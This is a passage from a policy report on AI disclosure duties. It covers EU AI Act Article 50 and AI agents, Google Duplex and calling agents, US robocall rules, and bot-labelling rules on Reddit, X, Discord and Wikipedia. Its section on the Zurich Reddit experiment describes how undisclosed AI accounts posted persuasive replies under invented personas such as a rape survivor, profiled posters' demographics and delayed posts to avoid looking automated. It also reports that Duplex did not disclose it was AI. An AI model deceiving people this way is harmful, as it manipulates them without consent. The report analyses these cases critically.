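| Human review of AI messages | Not addressed | No notice needed if a human properly reviews and sends the message |

### Whether the Act supports this duty

Article 50(1) requires that people be told "that they are interacting with an AI system", but not whom the system is acting for. A landlord who reads "I am an AI agent" has therefore been told all that this wording requires, even if the message doesn't identify the agent's principal.

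The best argument for requiring agents to say whom they act for rests on the purpose of Article 50. According to the European Commission, the article aims to reduce impersonation, deception and fraud, and to let people decide how far to trust an interaction. An AI label alone does not fully serve those aims. A tenant who knows she is talking to an AI might still tell it how much rent she can afford because she thinks it represents a tenants' association, when it represents the landlord.

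That argument shows why the duty would be useful, but a court would also have to find it in the text, and several facts count against that. The guidelines' paragraph on what the notice must contain mentions only the AI's artificial nature. The May draft did not include the duty, so commenters had no proposed wording to respond to. When the EU's legislators amended the Act in 2026, they changed one paragraph of Article 50 but not Article 50(1). The law firm Bird & Bird, in an analysis of the draft for Conventus Law, wrote that the Commission had considered adding rules on agents to those amendments and decided not to. The firm saw the draft as an attempt to settle by interpretation a question the legislation had left open, and the final version goes further in doing so.

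The guidelines also stretch the text by covering every agent "capable" of interacting with people. The Act covers systems "intended" to do so, and Stibbe lawyers point out on Lexgo that the guidelines go beyond this literal wording. This extension is easier to defend, because a provider that sells an agent for handling correspondence can hardly say it did not intend the agent to write to people.

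If a provider's agent says that it is AI but does not name its principal, the provider would therefore have a good chance of defeating a fine in court. Few companies may want to try. Bird & Bird expects national authorities to follow the guidelines closely, and law firms are already telling clients that the duty is a requirement. Paul Weiss' *EU finalises transparency rules for AI-generated content*, for example, says that agents "must disclose" both that they are AI and whom they act for. Regulators may be less uniform. *Interactive AI systems that interact directly with individuals*, which explains the guidelines to providers and comes from Slovenia's communications regulator, AKOS, counts agents as interactive systems but does not mention naming the principal.

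The guidelines also do not explain how specifically the agent must identify whom it acts for. A restaurant that hears "I am calling for a customer" might know enough to judge the call, but it would not be able to hold anyone accountable, and accountability is one of the Commission's reasons for the duty. Giving the customer's full name would make that possible but leave the customer with less privacy.

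### An agent that writes to a landlord

Suppose a tenant's boiler breaks, and she asks her agent to email her landlord and negotiate a rent reduction until he repairs it. The agent writes the email, sends it from her account and answers his replies. All four conditions hold, and nothing about the email makes the use of AI obvious. The provider is therefore required to design the agent to put a notice in the email, such as "This message is from an AI agent acting for Marta Klein, your tenant in flat 4."

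The landlord already knows from the address whose email it is, so he learns little from the second half of the notice. He would learn more from it if the agent wrote from its own address to ask about a vacant flat, when he might want to know whether it represented a family or a company that sublets to tourists.

Article 50(1) puts the duty on the agent's provider, not on people who merely use the agent, so the tenant would not break it by deleting the notice. A provider that offered a button to remove the notice would be taking a risk, because it must ensure that people are consistently informed, whoever the user is.

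Suppose the agent only drafts the email, and the tenant reads it, corrects the date on which the boiler broke and sends it. The landlord is then dealing with her and does not need to be told that AI wrote the text. The European Commission accepts this where humans have "properly reviewed and sent" the output and are the main people in the conversation. It adds that the mere possibility of human review does not remove the duty, so a provider cannot avoid disclosure by adding an "edit" button that few people use.

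The guidelines define human review of published text under Article 50(4) as a deliberate examination of the substance, including a check of the facts, by someone with relevant knowledge. A spelling check is not enough. They do not define a proper review for private messages, which the Commission does not regard as published, so the Article 50(4) definition is only a guide there. The Stibbe lawyers draw a comparison with EU data protection law, which restricts decisions made solely by automated means, and similarly conclude that the human must genuinely assess the text and cannot just copy and paste it.

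The tenant would meet this standard easily, since she knows when her boiler broke. A user who approves twenty drafts in a minute from her phone is a harder case. She has sent them but hardly reviewed them, so the provider probably still has to disclose. But the provider designs the agent before it knows how carefully anyone will read. It could show the whole draft before the "send" button works, or keep the notice unless the user edits the text, but neither would prove that she had read the draft, and the landlord can't check whether she did.

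The duty to mark the text under Article 50(2) is separate and has no exception for human review. The table shows how the two duties apply to the same email.

| What happens | Notice to the landlord | Machine-readable marking |
|---|---|---|
| The agent writes and sends the email | Required | Required |
| The agent writes it and the tenant approves it unread | Probably required | Required |
| The agent writes it; the tenant checks it and sends it | Not required | Required |
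| The tenant writes and sends it after AI corrects the spelling | Not required | Not required |
| The landlord's AI agent handles the email and nobody reads it | Not required | Not required |

The last row changes if the landlord's agent passes the message on to him. The Stibbe lawyers note that communication between machines loses its exemption when it is part of a chain that leads to a person.

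### The argument for labelling what agents do

Agents also click, buy and vote, and these actions can mislead people even when the agent writes nothing. Chan (2025) argued that Article 50(2) probably requires providers to label such actions too. The argument appeared in *Labeling of AI Agent Activity in Article 50*, a policy brief for the research organisation GovAI, published eight months before the final guidelines.

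The argument starts from the word "outputs" in Article 50(2), which requires providers of systems that generate synthetic text or other media to mark "the outputs of the AI system". Most current agents are such systems. The Act's definition of an AI system lists "decisions that can influence physical or virtual environments" as an example of an output. A purchase fits that description because it changes the user's bank balance and leads to a delivery. Chan adds that the list of examples is open-ended, and that many agents' actions take the form of text anyway.

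Chan's second point, about the rule's purpose, is that if thousands of agents like a political post, readers may mistake the likes for human opinion and change their own views. Labels would let a platform filter this activity or count it separately. A label could also identify the provider and carry a pseudonymous tag for the user, so that the platform could report abuse to the provider without learning the user's name.

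Adding labels is also technically simple. A web request is structured text, so a provider could add a line such as "AI_generated: True". It could mark clicks and cursor movements with an indicator that web pages can detect. Chan argues that providers should sign the labels digitally, because otherwise someone could label a real person's messages as AI-generated to discredit that person.

The European Commission rejected the main conclusion. Under its guidelines, a web request or browser action that people are not meant to perceive directly is not synthetic content, and providers do not have to mark it. The guidelines also exclude outputs that machines exchange and process without exposing them to humans. The May draft already contained both exclusions.

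Chan's reading is reasonable on the wording alone, since the article refers to the system's outputs without limiting them to media. The Commission's reading fits better with the rest of the sentence, which requires outputs to be detectable as "artificially generated or manipulated". People would naturally say this of a photograph, but not of a request for the weather forecast. Chan's reading also covers too much because, as Chan concedes, it would count the probabilities a model calculates for each next word as outputs, though hardly any user sees them.

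But the Commission's exclusions do not deal with Chan's best example, an agent liking a post. The exclusion for communication between machines does not fit well, because people can see the total go up even though they don't see the web request. The like seems to escape the marking duty only because people do not perceive the action "directly". If the agent comments under the same post, the provider must mark the comment because it is text that people read. Article 50(2) therefore covers a false crowd that writes comments but not one that only clicks.

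Chan also proposed wording for the EU's Code of Practice on AI-generated content, a voluntary code that providers can follow to show that they comply. The proposal expressly covered outgoing web requests and any action in a web browser. The final Code, from June 2026, has no such category. The European Commission's *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content* describes commitments on audio, image, video and text content. The Code does address verification, which also interests Chan. According to Slaughter and May's *Transparency of AI-generated content*, providers commit to using digitally signed metadata and imperceptible watermarks in several layers, because no single technique is good enough.

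These layers may do little for the tenant's email. Copying the draft into another program can remove the metadata, and Chan notes that watermarks are less reliable in short texts. Labels on web requests would be just as fragile. To address this, Chan suggests that websites could refuse requests without a valid label, as people might refuse calls from unknown numbers.

Reed Smith reports that about 190 organisations had signed the Code by the end of July 2026. The Code does not cover Article 50(1), so providers of agents have no equivalent code for disclosing that an agent is AI or whom it acts for.

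### Who falls outside the rules

Article 50(1) binds only providers, which leaves a gap for dishonest users. A reseller who uses an agent to book restaurant tables for profit is a deployer because his use is professional, but the article does not require deployers to announce their agents. If he modifies an agent and puts it into service under his own name, he becomes a provider and has to comply, even if he releases the software under an open-source licence.

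Under the final guidelines, the Act's exemption for purely personal use covers even people who make deepfakes in a personal capacity and share them on social media. The draft was stricter and, according to Bird & Bird's analysis for Conventus Law, did not exempt someone who made a deepfake of a local mayor that criticised the mayor's policies. In both versions, the provider of the tool must still mark the deepfake.

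Platforms that only host or transmit content have no duties under Article 50. The European Commission strongly encourages them to preserve labels and markings, but a social network that strips the metadata from an agent's post does not breach the article. The EU's Digital Services Act separately requires the largest platforms to assess and reduce systemic risks, including those from AI-generated disinformation.

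The Act does not apply to AI systems whose sole purpose is scientific research. Researchers using such a system to test whether people can tell an AI voice from a human one do not have to tell participants beforehand that a voice is AI, although ethical standards and data protection law still apply.

The law enforcement exception allows undercover AI agents if a law authorises their use to detect, prevent, investigate or prosecute crimes and protects the rights of others. The Commission's May draft would have let private actors such as banks and security companies use the exception, but the final version from July refers only to public authorities. The Commission also loosened the exception by dropping the draft's requirement that the authorising law specify the AI system. Chatbots that the public can use to report crimes must always disclose that they are AI.

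### Fines and enforcement

Breaches of Article 50 can lead to fines of up to €15 million or 3% of a company's worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. For small and medium-sized companies, the limit is the lower of the two. EU institutions can face fines of up to €750,000.

National market surveillance authorities, which enforce EU product rules, do most of the supervision. The European Commission's *Transparency obligations under Article 50 of the AI Act* explains that the Commission's AI Office is responsible when one company provides both the AI system and the general-purpose model behind it, or when the system is part of a very large platform or search engine. The AI Office would therefore supervise many of the best-known agents, while a national authority would supervise a start-up that builds its agent on another company's model.

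The duty to disclose has applied to both old and new systems since 2 August 2026. Providers of systems already on the market had until 2 December to start marking their outputs, so the marking duty has only just taken full effect. In August, Reed Smith described enforcement by market surveillance authorities as still to come. Consumer and data protection authorities were then doing most of the work of scrutinising synthetic content, under their own laws. A missing AI notice can breach consumer law if it misleads customers.

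Anyone who believes a provider has broken Article 50 can complain to a market surveillance authority. A landlord who suspects an unlabelled email came from an agent could complain, but he might not know which company to name. Paragraph 31 requires the agent to identify the person it acts for, but neither that paragraph nor Article 50 requires it to identify its provider, the company that has to comply.

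## Google Duplex and agents that telephone or write for a person

The public argument over whether a calling agent should announce itself began in May 2018, eight years before the EU's duty took effect. At Google's developer conference, chief executive Sundar Pichai played recordings of an AI system called Duplex making bookings by telephone with a hair salon and a restaurant. Duplex did not say that it was AI, and the staff evidently did not realise, according to Inquirer Technology's *Human-sounding Google Assistant sparks ethics questions* (2018). It also said "um" and "uh", as people do.

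TechCentral reported that the programmers in the audience cheered, but critics objected that Google was placing robots in conversations with people who did not know they were talking to one. Google's executives at first had no clear answer when asked whether such software should have to identify itself. Later that week, Meyer (2018) wrote in *Google Should Have Thought About Duplex's Ethical Issues Before Showing It Off* that the company seemed to have recognised the problem late. In a statement that NDTV quoted, Google promised to design the feature "with disclosure built-in" and described the recordings as an early demo.

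By November 2018 Google was using Duplex to call partner restaurants, though its employees still handled some of the calls. According to thevergetoday.pages.dev (2018), a copy of The Verge's website, Google promised to make clear when a caller was automated, but thought it enough for an employee to say that the call was "from Google". A host could therefore tell the two apart only by knowing that a caller who said just "from Google" was a person.

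### What agents say at the start of a call

Several companies now sell AI agents that make phone calls for users, as Google demonstrated with Duplex. In November 2026 Meta opened the calling feature of its personal agent, Muse, to US subscribers who pay at least $20 a month. *Meta brings Pixel-like Call for Me features to Muse for $20/month* (Keverenge, 2026) compares it with its rivals. Google's Call for Me telephones businesses from the user's own number. Grok Bot also calls individuals who have consented, and Anthropic's Claude can place calls through outside services such as AgentPhone.

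These companies publish little about how their agents introduce themselves. Google tells businesses that its automated calls book appointments, check waiting times and confirm prices for customers, but its help page does not give the opening words. Bland, whose software can place calls for Muse, lets the user choose the introduction. Its sample instruction tells the agent to "introduce yourself as my assistant". An agent that did only this would not disclose that it was AI or whom it was calling for. The European Commission does not accept the word "assistant" as adequate notice.

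An agent can send email from its user's own account without introducing itself. The recipient sees the user's name and will probably assume that the user wrote the message.

Some businesses find out that a caller is AI. A Meta employee who had Muse call his insurance company complained that "they keep hanging up on Muse when they hear it is AI" (quoted in Paul, 2026, *Exclusive-Meta testing a 'human concierge' for its new personal AI agent, Muse*). Muse may have announced itself, or the insurer's staff may have noticed on their own.

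Teng Ren, whose company AI Rudder sells a calling service for agents, thinks bad timing reveals that a caller is an AI. In a press release on LiveNews.co.nz, *CALL-E Lets AI Agents in ChatGPT, Muse and OpenClaw Make Real Phone* (2026), Ren describes a host who says "mm-hmm" to agree. The agent stops mid-sentence as if she had asked a question, so she realises it is AI and hangs up. Ren wants agents to handle pauses and interruptions as a person would. That would make calls less irritating, but it would also remove clues like the one that led Strauss, the London restaurateur, to ask whether his caller was a bot. Hosts would then depend more on the agent to say that it is an AI.

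### The US telephone rules

In January 2024, voters in New Hampshire received calls that imitated President Joe Biden's voice. The Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which regulates US telephone services, responded in February by ruling that AI-generated voices count as "artificial" under the Telephone Consumer Protection Act, a 1991 law against unwanted automated calls. According to the National Law Review, the FCC also proposed multimillion-dollar fines against the person behind the calls and the carrier that enabled them, which settled for $1 million.

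The ruling affects personal agents because the Act's restrictions are not limited to mass campaigns. According to the FCC, nobody may use an artificial voice to deliver a message in a call to a residential line without the prior express consent of the person called, unless an exemption applies. A similar rule covers mobile phones. Neither rule covers ordinary business landlines, which may be why most of these products call only businesses. It is less clear how the rules apply to a hairdresser who takes bookings on her own mobile.

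The Act also requires a caller that uses an artificial voice to identify itself at the start of the call and to give a telephone number during or after the message, as Perkins Coie notes. Congress wrote this rule with recorded messages in mind, where the organisation that wants the call also places it. When Muse telephones a restaurant, the "caller" could be either the diner who asked for the table or Meta, whose system dialled.

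In August 2024, the FCC's *Implications of Artificial Intelligence Technologies on Protecting Consumers From Unwanted Robocalls* proposed requiring callers to disclose at the start of an AI-generated call that it uses AI. Companies seeking consent for automated calls or texts would also have to say that the consent covers AI-generated ones. According to Manatt's *FCC Proposes AI Regulations*, the FCC asked whether a separate AI disclosure would add any value, whether it should prescribe the wording, and whether people should be able to refuse AI calls while still accepting other robocalls.

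The FCC took comments until 25 October 2024 (*FCC Sets October Comment Deadlines on NPRM for AI-Generated Calls and Texts*, 2024), and no final rule appears to have followed. An agent that telephones a US restaurant in December 2026 therefore seems to have a federal duty to say who is calling but not that it is AI. The telephone rules do not cover email.

### What the person called wants to know

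A restaurant host has practical reasons to want to know whether a caller is an AI. She may speak differently, repeat the booking more carefully or decide that a busy Friday evening is the wrong time for the call. She may also want to know who will hear or read what she says, since Google monitors and records its automated calls and Muse sends its user a transcript and a summary.

The identity of the customer an agent is calling for matters once the host has something to lose, such as a table she could have given to someone else. Before that, she may only need to know whether the customer is a diner or a reseller.

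### Why the user may not want to be named

The user's interest in privacy is strongest when she is only asking a question. Suppose her agent telephones three clinics to ask what a fertility test costs. The clinics don't need her name to quote a price, and if the agent gave her name at the start of each call, all three would learn that she might be having trouble conceiving.

Disclosing her name can also weaken her bargaining position. When Muse collects quotes from contractors, a contractor who hears her name might look up her address and guess how much she can afford. If he hears only that the caller is AI, he learns less about her, but he may suspect that the agent is also calling twenty of his competitors. He might then give a careless quote or none to save time, which would hurt her even though he has no prejudice against AI.

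Users also have an interest in knowing whether a human or an AI is making their call. In September 2026, Meta tested having human contractors place some of Muse's calls. Koebler (2026) reports in *Meta Tests Muse AI Agent Calls That Are Actually Made By Humans* that one employee who tried the feature shared information on the assumption that an AI would make the call, and learned only afterwards that the caller was human. Unlike in the Duplex recordings, where the person who answered the phone was fooled, the mistaken person here was the user, and a rule that requires only AI callers to identify themselves would not have helped her.

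### People who rely on an agent to speak

For some disabled people, a synthetic voice is the only practical way to use a telephone. The FCC's proposal would have exempted non-telemarketing calls by people with speech or hearing disabilities who use AI or other technology to speak in an artificial voice. The National Law Review describes this as an exemption from the Act's requirements that would otherwise apply to such calls, so it would have covered more than the new AI notice.

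The exemption makes most sense for someone who types her own words and has software speak them. She is taking part in the conversation, and an announcement that "this call uses AI" could lead the host to think that no person is on the line. The EU similarly requires no notice for messages that a human has properly reviewed and sent. It is less clear whether the exemption would have covered a deaf user who tells Muse to book a table and reads the result later. She depends on the technology just as much, but the host would be talking to an agent that chooses its own words.

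A general rule that agents must announce themselves would put this second user at a disadvantage if businesses hang up on them. She could explain that she is deaf, but that would mean revealing a disability to a stranger to get the same service as everyone else.

### Evidence that businesses treat agents worse

The best evidence comes from Meta's internal posts, which Paul saw. After complaints such as the one about the insurer, Meta turned on the human callers for half of its employees. A vice president wrote that in some tests human callers could raise the success rate to 95–98%, compared with an unspecified "lower percentage" for AI. She also admitted that starting the test without proper disclosures had been "a miss", and said that Meta had withdrawn the feature for now.

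These figures do not show how much of the gap comes from people refusing to deal with AI. Some calls may have failed because Muse misheard a name or interrupted at the wrong moment, as in Ren's example. Separating the two causes would require varying the announcement while keeping the rest of the call the same, as researchers have done with sales calls.

Other reports describe similar resistance but add little detail. *What Muse's paid-only AI phone calls mean for you* (Owen, 2026) relays a TechCrunch report that many businesses hang up on AI callers. *UK Restaurants Push Back on AI Booking Bots After Meta's Muse Launch* (Kowalski, 2026) reports that restaurants in Britain have complained about agents making bookings. Muse had not officially launched there in mid-November, so some of those calls may have come from other companies' agents.

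Human callers did not guarantee fair treatment either. One Meta employee asked Muse to negotiate his internet bill, and the transcript showed that the contractor who phoned for him made a racist reference. Meta apologised to the employee and said the contractor would not work on its projects again.

### Whether a business may refuse an agent or charge it more

Private businesses in the United States and Britain can generally refuse customers, except on grounds the law protects, such as race or disability. Being an AI agent is not a protected ground. A restaurant host can already stop Google's calls by saying "Please stop calling my business" or by turning them off in the restaurant's Google profile. This doesn't stop calls from Muse or Grok Bot, so a restaurant that wants no AI callers has to refuse each company separately.

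The law is less settled where the agent's user is disabled. Britain's Equality Act 2010 requires service providers to make reasonable adjustments for disabled people. In *AI Agents Hit The Phones*, Loosemore (2026) asks whether accepting a call from a disabled person's agent could be such an adjustment. Loosemore, who advises organisations on their services, also worries that people without a real need will use the Act to force businesses to deal with their agents.

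A close precedent in the United States is the relay services that deaf people have long used, in which an operator reads their typed words aloud to the person they are calling. Regulations under the Americans with Disabilities Act require businesses to answer relay calls as they answer other calls. Commercial agents such as Muse are not approved relay services, so the rule does not cover them, but the reason for it still applies when a deaf person uses one.

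There seems to be no documented case of a business charging more because an AI agent made the call. A restaurant could justify a deposit if agents' bookings led to more empty tables, though requiring one from anyone who gives no verifiable contact details would be fairer. A flat surcharge on AI callers would apply to both deaf diners and resellers, and resellers could more easily pass the cost on.

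California's AB 1609 will let customers of large companies ask for a person instead of a chatbot, but a small restaurant has no matching right to ask for the diner instead of the diner's AI agent.

### Disclosing AI at once and the name later

One compromise is for the agent to say immediately that it is AI, and to name its principal only when the counterpart needs the name to go further. Here is how that could work for some common errands:

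| Errand | What the agent discloses at the start | When it gives the name |
|---|---|---|
| Asking whether a shop has an item in stock | It is AI | Never |
| Getting a contractor's quote | It is AI, calling for a private customer | When the customer accepts a visit |
| Booking a table | It is AI, calling for a diner | Before the restaurant holds the table |
| Emailing a landlord about a vacant flat | It is AI, writing for a family | When arranging a viewing |
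| Disputing an insurance claim | It is AI, calling for a policyholder | Before anyone discusses the policy |

This would protect the woman calling the clinics without disadvantaging the clinics. It fits less well with the European Commission's guidelines, which do not provide for naming the principal later, although "a private customer" might be precise enough to satisfy them.

The compromise also depends on whose phone number the agent uses. Call for Me uses the user's own number, so a business may be able to identify her from its records before the agent speaks. An agent with its own number reveals less, but the restaurant then has no easy way to reach a diner who doesn't turn up. The company behind the agent could keep the diner's contact details and pass on a complaint, if the restaurant knows which company to ask. The agent should therefore name that company at the start of the call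 too, as Google's callers did in 2018.

A live handover might help a user whose insurer hangs up on hearing the word "AI", though withholding the name does not. Oberoi (2026), in *Google's new Call for Me feature does exactly what it sounds like*, describes how a user can follow a transcript of the call and take over at any point, so the agent could offer to put her on the line before the insurer hangs up. This works only if she is free at that moment and able to speak on the phone. For a deaf user, the insurer would need to keep talking to the agent or offer an alternative, such as a text chat with its staff.

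## The undisclosed AI accounts on Reddit and the rules platforms set

Between November 2024 and March 2025, researchers linked to the University of Zurich secretly ran AI accounts on r/changemyview, a debating forum on Reddit. Readers had only the text and an account name to go on, whereas a restaurant host who answers the phone can listen for odd pauses and ask whether the caller is a bot. California's SB 1001 would not have covered the accounts because they were not selling anything or seeking votes, and the EU's disclosure duty did not yet apply. The accounts most clearly broke the rules set by Reddit and the forum's volunteer moderators.

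### How the experiment worked

On r/changemyview, which had about 3.8 million users, people post an opinion and invite others to argue against it. If a reply makes the poster reconsider, they award it a "delta". The researchers used deltas to measure persuasion and described their method in an unpublished draft, *Can AI Change Your View?* (2025).

Their software picked out new posts that AI models could answer without knowing about events after 2023. It then assigned each post at random to one of three treatments:

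- **Generic:** the model saw only the post's title and text.
- **Personalised:** a second model read the poster's last 100 posts and comments and guessed their gender, age, ethnicity, location and political orientation. The model writing the reply received these guesses.
- **Community-aligned:** the researchers used a model they had trained on comments that had earned deltas in the past.

For each post, the software generated 16 candidate replies, and an AI judge compared them in a knockout tournament. A researcher checked the comments for harmful content. The account posted the winning reply after a random delay, typically about 15 minutes, so that it would not look suspiciously fast.

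Many of the replies included an invented life story. In 404 Media's *Researchers Secretly Ran a Massive, Unauthorized AI Persuasion Experiment on Reddit Users*, one account calls itself "a male survivor of (willing to call it) statutory rape". Another wrote as a Black man criticising Black Lives Matter, and a third claimed to work at a domestic violence shelter. The moderators' announcement (CMV Mod Team, 2025, in *META*) also lists the personas of a trauma counsellor and a patient who had received poor care in a foreign hospital. When the researchers checked for harm, they evidently did not count false biographies.

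In *How Far Did They Go?*, Jaidka and Ahmed (2026) analysed 1,532 of the comments after the moderators released them, using a language model to label them and checking samples of its work. About 43% of the comments claimed an identity or experience in the first person. They also found disagreement in 93% of comments and treat this as part of a distinctively combative style, but this figure is less informative because the forum requires every direct reply to a post to challenge the post.

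### What the draft reported

The AI comments earned deltas three to six times as often as human ones:

| Author of the comment | Share that earned a delta | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| AI, personalised | 18% | 13–25% |
| AI, generic | 17% | 12–23% |
| AI, community-aligned | 9% | 5–14% |
| Human users | 3% | 2–3% |

The first two intervals overlap almost completely, so the experiment gives no good evidence that profiling the posters made the AI more persuasive. The moderators and Reddit's users objected strongly to the profiling.

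The human figure is also a low baseline, because it covers direct replies from everyone on the forum, including hurried one-sentence replies, while each AI reply was the best of 16 attempts. The researchers made a fairer comparison with individual users who had posted at least 30 comments in the previous year. The personalised replies still did better than 99% of these users, and better than 98% of a smaller group who had already earned many deltas.

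More seriously, the researchers dropped 583 of their 1,061 posts, more than half, because someone had deleted them. If posters were more likely to delete a discussion when the AI's reply annoyed them, the remaining posts would make the AI look more persuasive than it was. Pursuit's *We can’t tell if we’re being persuaded by a person* criticises the lack of controls for deleted posts, for trolls and other bots, and for how the forum's reward system works. Giving a delta is also a public courtesy on a forum where people come to have their minds changed, and nobody checked whether the posters still held their new opinions a week later.

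The experiment cannot show what a disclosure rule would have achieved, because none of the three treatments disclosed the AI. It also did not test whether the invented biographies helped, and Jaidka and Ahmed could not check this afterwards because the released comments do not record which treatment produced them. *LLM-Based Bot Broadens the Range of Arguments in Online Discussions* (Vuk, Sarasua and Gilardi, 2025) found that a bot openly labelled as AI still widened the range of arguments, so an AI does not always need secrecy to contribute to a debate.

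An AI label would have exposed the fake survivor's story as false, since an AI cannot have been a victim at 15. But the poster still would not have known that another model had read their old comments to work out their age and politics.

### Who noticed the accounts

The researchers launched 34 accounts, according to *Reddit slams ‘unethical experiment’ that deployed secret AI bots in forum* (Ho, 2025). Within two weeks, 21 of them had been "shadow-banned", meaning they could still see the forum but other users could not see their posts. The remaining 13 averaged 10 to 15 comments a day, which must be their combined output because the moderators put the experiment's total at about 1,700.

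Reddit banned most of the accounts early. 404 Media's *Reddit Issuing 'Formal Legal Demands' Against Researchers Who Conducted Secret AI Experiment* reports that the company learned of the experiment only afterwards, according to its chief legal officer, Ben Lee. The bans may have been a reaction to spam-like behaviour, such as new accounts commenting often, rather than to anything in the text. The surviving accounts collected more than 10,000 points of "karma", Reddit's measure of reputation.

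The draft states that users never raised concerns that AI had written the comments. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because the forum's rules discourage such accusations in public. When the moderators announced the experiment, they had to explain that Rule 3 would not stop people from discussing the fake accounts under that post. A user who suspected a bot in January might have said nothing, or reported it privately. The moderators would have received any private reports, but their announcement does not mention earlier suspicions. They learned of the experiment when the researchers wrote to them on 17 March 2025.

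A person also read every comment before it was posted, a check that an ordinary spammer's accounts would lack. However, the models dated from 2024, and today's are unlikely to be easier to spot.

### Why the researchers withdrew the study

The researchers submitted the project to a University of Zurich ethics committee in April 2024 as one of four related studies. The committee called it "exceptionally challenging" and advised the researchers to inform participants as much as possible and to comply fully with the platform's rules. This advice was not binding, and the researchers did neither. The moderators also complained that the team had switched from the "values based arguments" in its application to personalised ones without consulting the committee again.

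The researchers argued that people behave differently when they know someone is trying to persuade them, so only a secret experiment could show what a malicious operator might achieve. The moderators replied that OpenAI had studied persuasion using a downloaded copy of the forum, without experimenting on people who had not consented. Comparing arguments on an archive is much safer, although it cannot show how the original posters would have responded to the AI. The researchers therefore had a scientific reason for a live test, but that does not explain why they never asked the moderators, who had helped more than a dozen research teams before, whether some form of it would be acceptable.

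The moderators filed an ethics complaint and asked the university to prevent publication. According to Retraction Watch's *Experiment using AI-generated posts on Reddit draws fire for ethics concerns* (2025), the committee had given the principal investigator a formal warning but thought suppressing the findings would be disproportionate, since the risks were "minimal". The moderators told their users about the experiment on 26 April. Two days later Lee called it "deeply wrong on both a moral and legal level" and announced formal legal demands. Reddit banned the accounts, and by 30 April the researchers had decided not to publish. They later issued a full apology.

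The university also distanced itself from the work. Swissinfo's *How a fake news study tested ethical research boundaries* reports the university's explanation that the lead researcher left in September 2024, before the experiment began, and that the researchers are responsible. As a result, Zurich's data protection commissioner was unsure whether to investigate the university or individuals over the profiling.

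The moderators had feared that publication would encourage others to experiment on their users. The paper was withheld, but experiments on Reddit have continued. *A field experiment of social influence and behavioral contagion with bots* (2026) describes automated accounts that gave users awards. Some posed as human, and others disclosed that they were bots. The researchers did not seek informed consent either.

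### Reddit's labels and human checks

Reddit told Research Live that it had improved its automated detection because of the incident (*Researchers used Reddit to conduct undisclosed AI-based study*). In March 2026 it announced a broader policy under the headline "Humans welcome (bots must wear name tags)". Developers register their automated accounts, which then carry an [App] label beside their names. The labels began appearing on account profiles on 31 March (Help Net Security, *Reddit declares war on bad bot activity*, 2026).

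Reddit asks accounts to prove that they are human only if their behaviour looks automated, and it may restrict those that fail. PPC Land (2026) describes three kinds of check. The lightest is a passkey, a login method that requires a physical action, such as touching a fingerprint sensor. It shows that a person was probably present, but one person could pass the check for many accounts. Services such as World ID can also show that each account belongs to a different individual. Reddit uses the third kind, government identity checks, only where the law requires them, as in Britain and Australia.

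Engadget's *Reddit will prompt some accounts to 'verify humanness' in latest bot crackdown* quotes the company as aiming to "confirm humanness", not identity. Reddit wants a human behind the account, but it has no sitewide rule against people posting AI-written text and leaves that decision to moderators, who can set rules for their own communities.

So the Zurich accounts might well have passed. A researcher was reviewing every comment and could have touched the sensor whenever Reddit asked. One person could have done this for all 13 accounts unless Reddit had required a check like World ID. The comments would still have broken r/changemyview's own ban on undisclosed AI, but its moderators would have been no better at detecting them.

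Reddit's *Responsible Builder Policy*, also new, applies more directly to researchers. It requires anyone who wants to use Reddit's programming interface (API), through which software reads and posts, to get approval first and not to disguise their purpose. A team that controls ordinary accounts through a web browser would not need to apply, so the policy mostly affects people who are willing to explain what they are doing.

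Reddit removes about 100,000 bot accounts a day. In July 2026, its updated AI systems were also preventing about 25,000 spam posts and comments a day, according to Hutchinson's *Reddit reports more than 23 million daily spam views* (2026). These figures don't measure what share of AI accounts Reddit misses. Novaknown's *Reddit Sells 'Human Conversation' It Doesn't Check Is Human* (2026) points out that Reddit still checks only accounts it already suspects, and that upvotes cost about two cents each. A company can buy an old account, post as a satisfied customer and pay for enough upvotes to get noticed.

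Stricter detection would also harm some human users. Reddit counts users' comments that call out suspected bots as evidence, so people could use false accusations to force an opponent through a human check. The Electronic Frontier Foundation made the same objection in 2018 to California's plan for handling reports of bots. Reddit's announcement did not include specific safeguards against false accusations.

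### Other platforms' rules

The *Developer Agreement* of X, formerly Twitter, requires operators of automated accounts that use its API to switch on an "Automated" label and to state in the profile that the account is a bot and who runs it. Readers can therefore see who is responsible for the account, which Reddit's label doesn't show. But an operator who wants to deceive people can leave the label off. X bans automation that bypasses its API, such as scripts that operate the website, and can permanently suspend accounts for it.

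Discord and Telegram, two messaging services, rely less on the operator's honesty. Developers create bots through a separate process that gives them a different type of account from a person's. Discord automatically puts an "APP" tag beside the bot's name, while Telegram shows that the account is a bot and normally requires its username to end in "bot", so developers don't have to remember to add a label. These labels don't appear on ordinary accounts that somebody secretly automates. Discord forbids this and can close the account, but it has to detect the automation first.

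Meta's developer policy is narrower. It requires businesses that use automated chats on Messenger to disclose the automation where the law requires it, and mentions California and Germany in particular. California's SB 1001 has therefore had some influence through a platform's rules, even without any known court cases.

Wikipedia is unusual in examining a bot before letting it work. On the English-language edition, the operator explains what the bot will do and applies to a group of experienced volunteers, who normally approve a short trial and inspect the edits. An approved bot gets its own account, and its edits are marked in the lists editors use to monitor changes. Administrators can block a bot that malfunctions or runs without approval.

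| Platform | Who declares the bot | What people see | How the platform checks | What can happen to violators |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reddit | Developer registers it | [App] beside the name | Automated detection, user reports, human checks on suspicious accounts | Restriction or removal |
| X | Operator switches on the label | "Automated" label and the operator's name in the profile | Mostly after the fact | Suspension |
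| Discord | Developer creates a bot account | "APP" beside the name | Bot accounts get the tag automatically; Discord looks for automated personal accounts | Account closure |
| Wikipedia (English) | Operator applies for approval | Bot account, operator's name and marked edits | Volunteers review a trial, and editors watch afterwards | Block |

Wikipedia's system probably gives the best assurance, because somebody looks at what the bot does. The wait is justified for a bot that will fix the same formatting error 50,000 times, but it would make little sense for a reader who asks her personal agent to correct one date.

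The other platforms' labels suit personal agents badly for a different reason. They apply to a whole account rather than to individual messages. Suppose a woman writes most of her own posts but lets her agent answer questions about a sofa she is selling. Her friends will think a machine wrote everything if she labels the account as automated, but buyers will think they are talking to her if she doesn't. Reddit already has a version of this problem. PPC Land notes that a moderator who uses a script for repetitive chores could receive the [App] label even if she writes all her comments herself.

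### China's duty on platforms to check

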